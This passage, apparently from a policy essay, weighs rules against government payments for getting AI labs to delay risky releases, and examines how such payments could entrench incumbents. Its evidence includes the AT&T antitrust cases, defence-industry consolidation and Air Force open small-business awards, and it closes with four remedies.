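On 30 November OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman suggested that labs agree on limits to how far AI may surpass human ability, and that a lab be required to show its safeguards are adequate before passing each limit. OpenAI proposed measuring ability by how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied that labs could easily game this measure and would turn to other training methods that make models more capable without improving the score. Holmström and Milgrom's problem arises here too, although the measure is used to set a limit rather than a reward.

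Not every agreement among labs affects how fast they develop AI. In September, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. Gan notes that it has no penalties and doesn't limit development speed, so each lab still gains as much as before by going faster.

### When a rule works better, and when it doesn't

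A rule works better than payment when the danger comes from the labs' own products and the main drawback of waiting is falling behind other labs. Most decisions about release dates seem to fit this description. A rule also covers labs that would refuse payment. A lab that underestimates the danger of its model is the least likely to accept money for waiting, because it will see little value in more testing.

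The case for a rule is weaker if the rule can't cover some competitors. If a foreign lab can take the $9 million a week that American labs give up, the American labs are back to losing $15 million. Neither a rule nor payment would slow the foreign lab, but payment could make up for what American labs lose to it. Amodei opposes stopping AI development altogether partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

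Payment can also be more selective than a fixed testing period. A three-week rule applies equally to a new frontier model and to a minor update whose third week of testing is worth only $1 million. An offer of $8 million a week would persuade the lab with the frontier model to wait for the third week, but not the lab with the minor update, which would still lose $7 million by waiting. Officials wouldn't have to decide in advance which model needed more testing. But each lab would decide based on what testing is worth to itself, and it may ignore most of the danger to the public.

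Some requests have little to do with a fault in the lab's product. If intelligence officials want a lab to keep a scientific discovery secret, lend its experts to the government for several months, or help test a rival's model, the lab is providing a service and has a reasonable claim to payment. An industry-wide rule would make little sense if only one lab had made the discovery.

The government can also give the lab more reason to wait without paying it. If help from government testers at CAISI raised the value of the third week of testing from $10 million to $16 million, the lab would wait that week at its own expense. Funding CAISI could therefore delay a dangerous release for less money than paying the lab would, and the testers could then examine the next company's model.

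## Whether payments protect established firms from competitors

Most of the payments proposed for AI would go to established firms, because the government wants commitments from the companies with the best models and the most computing power. The payments could make these companies harder for competitors to challenge, even if officials don't intend to favour them. That could eventually hurt safety too, because it is hard for a government to be strict with a company it can't replace.

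### Four routes to an advantage

Eligibility rules can shut out smaller firms. The Special Compute Zones proposal covers clusters of at least 5 gigawatts, so a company that rents a few thousand chips couldn't take part. A limit on the number of places can also keep new firms out. The Maritime Security Program pays for 60 ships, and while all of them stay enrolled, a new shipowner can join only if Congress funds more.

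Other firms are eligible but can't afford the fixed costs of clearances, secure buildings and audits, which are about as high for a small firm as for a large one. The Heritage Foundation (2022), a conservative think tank, lists "extraordinarily high compliance costs" and the expertise needed to deal with the contracting bureaucracy among the barriers to entering the defence industry.

The earlier example of a computing reserve shows how this works. A company that pledged 100,000 chips needed $36 million a year, or $360 per chip. Of that, $10 million paid for staying ready, and $26 million, or $260 per chip, covered its expected losses in a call-up. Suppose the government offers every company $360 per chip, and staying ready costs $10 million regardless of a company's size. The table gives yearly figures in millions of dollars.

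| Chips pledged | What the company needs | What it receives | Gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 12.6 | 3.6 | −9 |
| 100,000 | 36 | 36 | 0 |
| 1,000,000 | 270 | 360 | +90 |

The smallest company won't join, and the largest makes a profit of $90 million on an offer that looks the same for everybody.

Payment can also fund an established firm's next product. In the earlier example of weekly payments for delay, the lab ended up $19 million better off than without them and could spend that money on its next model. A rival outside the scheme would have to raise the same sum from investors. But $19 million matters little to a lab that has just raised $81 billion, so help in kind is probably the bigger advantage. A lab that gets electricity three months early can start training its next model that much sooner.

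Finally, officials may come to defend their supplier. An agency that relies on one company has a reason to oppose anything that might weaken that company, even a lawsuit by another part of the same government. The Defense Department twice opposed such lawsuits against AT&T.

### AT&T and its defenders in the Pentagon

In January 1949 the Justice Department sued AT&T, which ran most of the American telephone system, for monopolising telephone equipment. The department wanted AT&T to give up Western Electric, its manufacturing company. Four months later President Truman (1949) wrote to AT&T's president asking that Bell Laboratories, the company's research arm, take over the Sandia Laboratory in New Mexico, which worked on atomic weapons. Truman called this "an exceptional service in the national interest". AT&T agreed and ran Sandia without taking a profit, so any reward was official goodwill.

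By the mid-1950s AT&T was also building missiles and was about to receive a major contract for SAGE, an air-defence system. AT&T persuaded Defense Department officials that splitting up the company would damage its ability to meet military needs, and they lobbied the head of the Antitrust Division to dismiss the case, according to History of Computer Communications' *The U.S. vs. Western Union Lawsuit* (the title misnames Western Electric).

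The department did not get the case dismissed, but AT&T kept Western Electric under a January 1956 settlement called a consent decree. In return, AT&T had to license its patents and stay out of any business except regulated communications, which excluded it from the computer business.

It is hard to say how much the Defense Department's support helped AT&T, which might have stayed intact without it. Judge Harold Greene (1981), in *United States v. American Tel. and Tel. Co*, wrote that the settlement rested at least partly on defence considerations. But the Federal Judicial Center's *The Breakup of "Ma Bell"* reports that the Federal Communications Commission had also told the Justice Department that AT&T did not need to give up Western Electric. The Eisenhower administration, which was friendlier to business than Truman's, had inherited 144 antitrust cases and wanted to settle as many as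 it could.

The Defense Department's part in the second case is much better documented. The Justice Department sued again in 1974, this time to separate AT&T from its local telephone companies as well as Western Electric. During the trial in 1981, AT&T offered as evidence a study in which the Defense Department concluded that the military needed the Bell System to continue as "a regulated ... monopoly". The department argued that separating local from long-distance service would substantially harm national defence.

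Greene held a hearing on where the study had come from. The department had relied almost entirely on AT&T's employees for the technical content, though they hadn't written the study, and nobody at the department had seriously checked it. The department's lawyers had also asked for help from an association of independent telephone companies that largely sided with AT&T, but hadn't approached any company that favoured a breakup. Only AT&T got to comment on the draft. The department distributed 44 copies of the finished study, 43 to government agencies and one to AT&T.

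Greene found that AT&T had done nothing wrong in helping, but that the department's conduct overall was improper. He admitted the study as evidence but gave it less weight than he would have given an independent one. He also accepted that the department would have reached the same opinion without AT&T's help, because it had held that opinion since at least 1956. The officials were probably sincere. They had depended on AT&T for so long that they had no other source of knowledge about the network.

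The Defense Department's opposition did not prevent the breakup of AT&T. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger opposed the antitrust lawsuit against the company, and a task force from several departments formally recommended that President Reagan have it dropped. The decision fell to William Baxter, the new head of the Antitrust Division, who went ahead. The attorney general backed Baxter, mainly to protect the Justice Department's independence. In January 1982 AT&T agreed to give up its local telephone companies, the separation the Defense Department had warned against. It kept Western Electric and Bell Laboratories, and the government let it enter the computer business.

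That September the White House set up a committee of about thirty heads of telecommunications and computer companies to advise on emergency communications. So the government found a way to work with several firms, although coordinating them was harder than working with AT&T alone.

### What happened when Bell had to share its patents

The 1956 settlement also provides a test of whether an incumbent's technology holds back other firms. Under it, Bell had to license all its existing patents free of charge. (The Federal Judicial Center mentions reasonable royalties, which probably applied to later patents.)

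*How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017) compared the number of later inventions that built on Bell's patents with the number that built on similar patents, held by other owners, that the settlement didn't affect. Free licensing increased the number building on Bell's patents by 17 percent. Young and small companies accounted for most of the increase.

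However, Watzinger and colleagues reported in the 2020 published version that the increase was lasting but occurred only outside telecommunications. This is probably because Bell still bought most of its telecommunications equipment from Western Electric, so a newcomer with a better switch and a free licence had few potential customers. In other industries, newcomers could use Bell's inventions knowing that the settlement kept Bell out.

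The study can't show what a breakup in 1956 would have done, since none happened. But it suggests that access to an incumbent's technology does little for newcomers while the incumbent controls the market. For example, if the government made a lab it pays share its safety methods, small developers would benefit but still might not win any of the lab's government business.

### Fewer weapons makers, and a better way to find new ones

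The defence industry has become much more concentrated since the Cold War. The Department of Defense's *State of Competition within the Defense Industrial Base* (2022) reports that the number of aerospace and defence prime contractors, which deal directly with the government, fell from 51 to 5. Between 1990 and 2020, the number of tactical missile makers fell from 13 to 3, surface warship makers from 8 to 2, and tracked combat vehicle makers from 3 to 1. For major weapons and equipment, only 15 to 40 percent of spending goes through contracts with at least two bidders.

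These figures don't show that government payments protected established firms. Much of the decline had already happened by 1998, after military budgets had fallen, and the department found that mergers generally increase when there is less money. It also reported that studies had found no strong link between consolidation and higher prices. It was more concerned about losing spare capacity and about suppliers having less reason to innovate. The count may also slightly exaggerate the problem, because it lists only Boeing and Lockheed Martin as makers of expendable rockets and leaves out SpaceX, whose main rocket is partly reusable.

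Better evidence on how payment affects newcomers comes from a change in the Air Force's research awards for small businesses. In a conventional competition, the Air Force asks for a specific product, such as a conductive coating to replace silver paint on aircraft. In 2018 it added open competitions, in which a firm could propose any technology it thought the Air Force might need.

*Opening up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2024) studied 2,283 firms that applied between 2017 and 2019 and had never won such an award. Three evaluators scored each proposal, and the budget determined the cut-off. The study compared firms on either side of the cut-off, giving more weight to those close to it. Firms just above it should be much like firms just below, so later differences between them are probably due to the award.

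An open award raised a firm's chance of later winning an ordinary defence contract by 11.4 percentage points, against an average of about 17 percent. It raised the chance of attracting venture capital by about 12 points and of obtaining a patent by 8.9 points. Conventional awards were worth $150,000, three times as much as open ones, but had no positive effect on any of these outcomes. They seemed to help firms win more awards from the same programme, though the evidence for this was weaker.

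Open competitions attracted somewhat different firms, so Howell and colleagues checked whether the results only reflected better applicants. Among 507 firms that had applied to a conventional competition before an open one, an open award still raised the chance of a defence contract by about 15 percentage points. The estimates have wide margins of error, and one of the researchers worked for the Air Force, but the results held up in many variations of the analysis. In 2022 Congress required every part of the Pentagon with such a programme to hold open competitions.

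Anduril, a weapons company founded in 2017, got its first government contract through an open award in 2019. By the end of 2023 it had won at least $756 million in contracts, and in 2024 it beat Boeing and Lockheed Martin for a place in a drone aircraft programme. It also belongs to the Space Force's commercial reserve, so it is becoming an established firm itself.

### Which AI companies could be paid

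OpenAI, Anthropic and Google lead in the most capable models, according to *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026) by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. The paper also lists Meta, xAI and the Chinese firms Alibaba and DeepSeek as contenders. If the government paid labs to delay dangerous models, it would probably pay only the American companies in this group, because smaller developers' models would seldom be dangerous enough.

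Fewer firms are eligible for military work. Of the four labs that signed Pentagon agreements in 2025, OpenAI, Google and xAI remain eligible, but Anthropic can't supply military systems unless it gets the September ruling overturned. A newcomer would need secure facilities and cleared staff. Anthropic's clearance took 18 months, and a start-up could run out of money in that time.

A computing reserve would mainly pay the large cloud companies. Google, Amazon and Microsoft have long held about two-thirds of the cloud market, as CNAS notes. Newer firms that rent out AI chips could also qualify if the fixed costs were low enough.

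Payments could hurt smaller developers, even those that never applied for them. Many smaller developers build products on a leading lab's model. When officials approved access to GPT-5.6 customer by customer, a company the officials knew had a better chance of early access than one they had never heard of. If payments made such restrictions more common, established customers would gain as well as established labs.

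Firms that publish their models' weights can't withdraw them afterwards, so they can't promise to suspend a model, watch for misuse or add a better classifier for everyone. They can only promise to delay publishing, or not to publish at all. Officials would have a sound safety reason to prefer dealing with labs that keep their weights secret, but that preference would also help those labs commercially.

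Compensation based on lost sales would make this worse. A publisher that gives its model away has few sales to lose, so the government would owe it almost nothing for a delay, while a closed lab could claim hundreds of millions of dollars. But the publisher's users might lose a great deal. CNAS cites estimates that open-weight models have about 30 percent of the market and cost about 90 percent less to use than comparable closed ones. If the government paid the publisher to hold back its next model, it would remove the cheaper option, and the closed lab would gain without receiving any public money. Customers might also turn to Chinese models, since most of the leading open ones are Chinese.

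### When a supplier becomes too big to fail

CNAS warns that the government could lose some of its power to protect national security if one AI provider became "too big to fail". A company with a monopoly on powerful AI would be so important to the country that it could resist rules it disliked. Officials could threaten to end its contracts, but everyone would know they couldn't do it.

No AI lab is now the Pentagon's only possible supplier. The Pentagon replaced Anthropic in most of its classified work within months, which it could not have done with only one supplier. In the AT&T case, by contrast, officials defended the company because they saw no alternative to its network. The risk of depending on one supplier is greater in chips. Nvidia leads that market by a wide margin, although other designers had about a third of it by the end of 2025.

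A company may benefit from seeming too big to fail even when it is far from having a monopoly. Leicht argues in *How To Grow Too Big To Fail* that this impression helps AI companies keep government support as the public turns against them, because a president would not want to preside over a stock market crash. Large government payments would strengthen the impression by giving officials a programme of their own to protect.

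However, having fewer labs might reduce the pressure to race. In Gan's model, a race between two labs is less likely to end in catastrophe than a race among three. CNAS also thinks a few companies are easier to coordinate than many. It expects companies in a wide-open market to be less willing to adopt demanding safety measures, such as safeguards that use an estimated 5 to 16 percent of the computing power needed to run a model. Two or three strong labs may therefore be safer than either one or twenty. But officials can't easily keep the number at two, and a payment scheme that drives out the third lab could later drive out the second.

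### Payment can also keep a competitor alive

Years can pass between major weapons programmes, and a company that loses one competition may disband its design team before the next. The Pentagon's review lists this as a cause of consolidation. A retainer could keep the loser in business. Suppose keeping its team together costs $50 million a year for six years, or $300 million in all. If a second bidder would lower the price of the next $10 billion programme by 5 percent, the government would save $500 million on the programme. The evidence that consolidation raises prices is weak, so the government might save nothing, but it would still have another possible supplier if the winner failed, which HHS lacked when it bought anthrax vaccine from Emergent.

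Sometimes the established firms are foreign. The Pentagon's support for MP Materials could discourage a second American rare-earth mine, but without that support, Chinese producers might have no American competitor.

Rules that come without payment can also favour large firms. If the law required outside tests that cost $20 million per model, testing one model would take 0.05% of revenue at a lab with $40 billion a year, but a fifth at a lab with $100 million. The government could solve this by paying for the tests itself, which would help newcomers. Rules whose cost grows with use, such as screening every request, are easier on small firms because a developer with few customers has few requests to screen.

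The AI market may also become concentrated whatever the government does. *Concentrating Intelligence*, a working paper on the market for large language models, finds that the high cost of computing power, data and skilled staff gives large developers an advantage. Payments for security commitments are unlikely to be the main cause of concentration as long as these costs run to tens of billions of dollars.

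### Four remedies

Under open enrolment, as in the airlines' reserve fleet, any firm that meets the technical requirements can join. This removes arbitrary limits on who can take part, but it doesn't help a firm that can't afford the fixed costs. In the table above, the company with 10,000 chips could enrol but would lose $9 million a year.

The government could fix this by paying the $10 million cost of readiness separately, plus $260 per chip. The small company would receive $12.6 million and break even. Its chips would be expensive, at $1,260 each a year, but the largest company would receive $90 million less than under the flat rate. That saving would pay for seven small companies with 70,000 chips in total.

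Competitive bidding limits overpayment, because a company that asks for too much loses to a cheaper one. But it needs at least two qualified bidders, and an incumbent that has already paid for its clearance can bid lower than a newcomer. Bidders may also cut safety along with the price, as the airlines' experience in the 1950s shows. Bidding would be a mistake when paying labs for restraint, because the lowest bids would come from the labs that lose least by waiting. Those are probably the labs with the least advanced models, so the government would be paying for the delays it needs least.

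Reserving a share of the money for entrants directly addresses fixed costs and incumbency, but the same firms can keep winning it. The small-business awards that Howell and colleagues studied are closed to large companies, yet in 2019 only about a quarter of the Pentagon's winners had received no award in the previous three years, compared with about half at the Department of Energy. A reserved share for AI should therefore exclude firms after one or two awards. It should also let applicants propose their own ideas, because a narrow list of requirements tends to describe what existing suppliers already make.

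In principle, an expiry date forces officials to reconsider a supplier. But Congress has kept renewing the Defense Production Act, so a date alone may achieve little. An expiry date would work better if the contract ended automatically unless the agency opened it to new bids. A term of two or three years would be reasonable for AI, where chips and models age quickly. The owner of a mine or factory needs a longer contract to recover the cost of building it.

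None of these remedies would stop an agency from taking its supplier's side in an antitrust case or a dispute over safety rules. The AT&T hearing suggests requiring an agency that opposes action against its supplier on security grounds to disclose which facts came from the supplier, have independent engineers check them, and hear from the supplier's competitors. These rules would be easier to write now, while several labs still compete. *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that waiting too long could let large technology companies extend their power across the AI industry.
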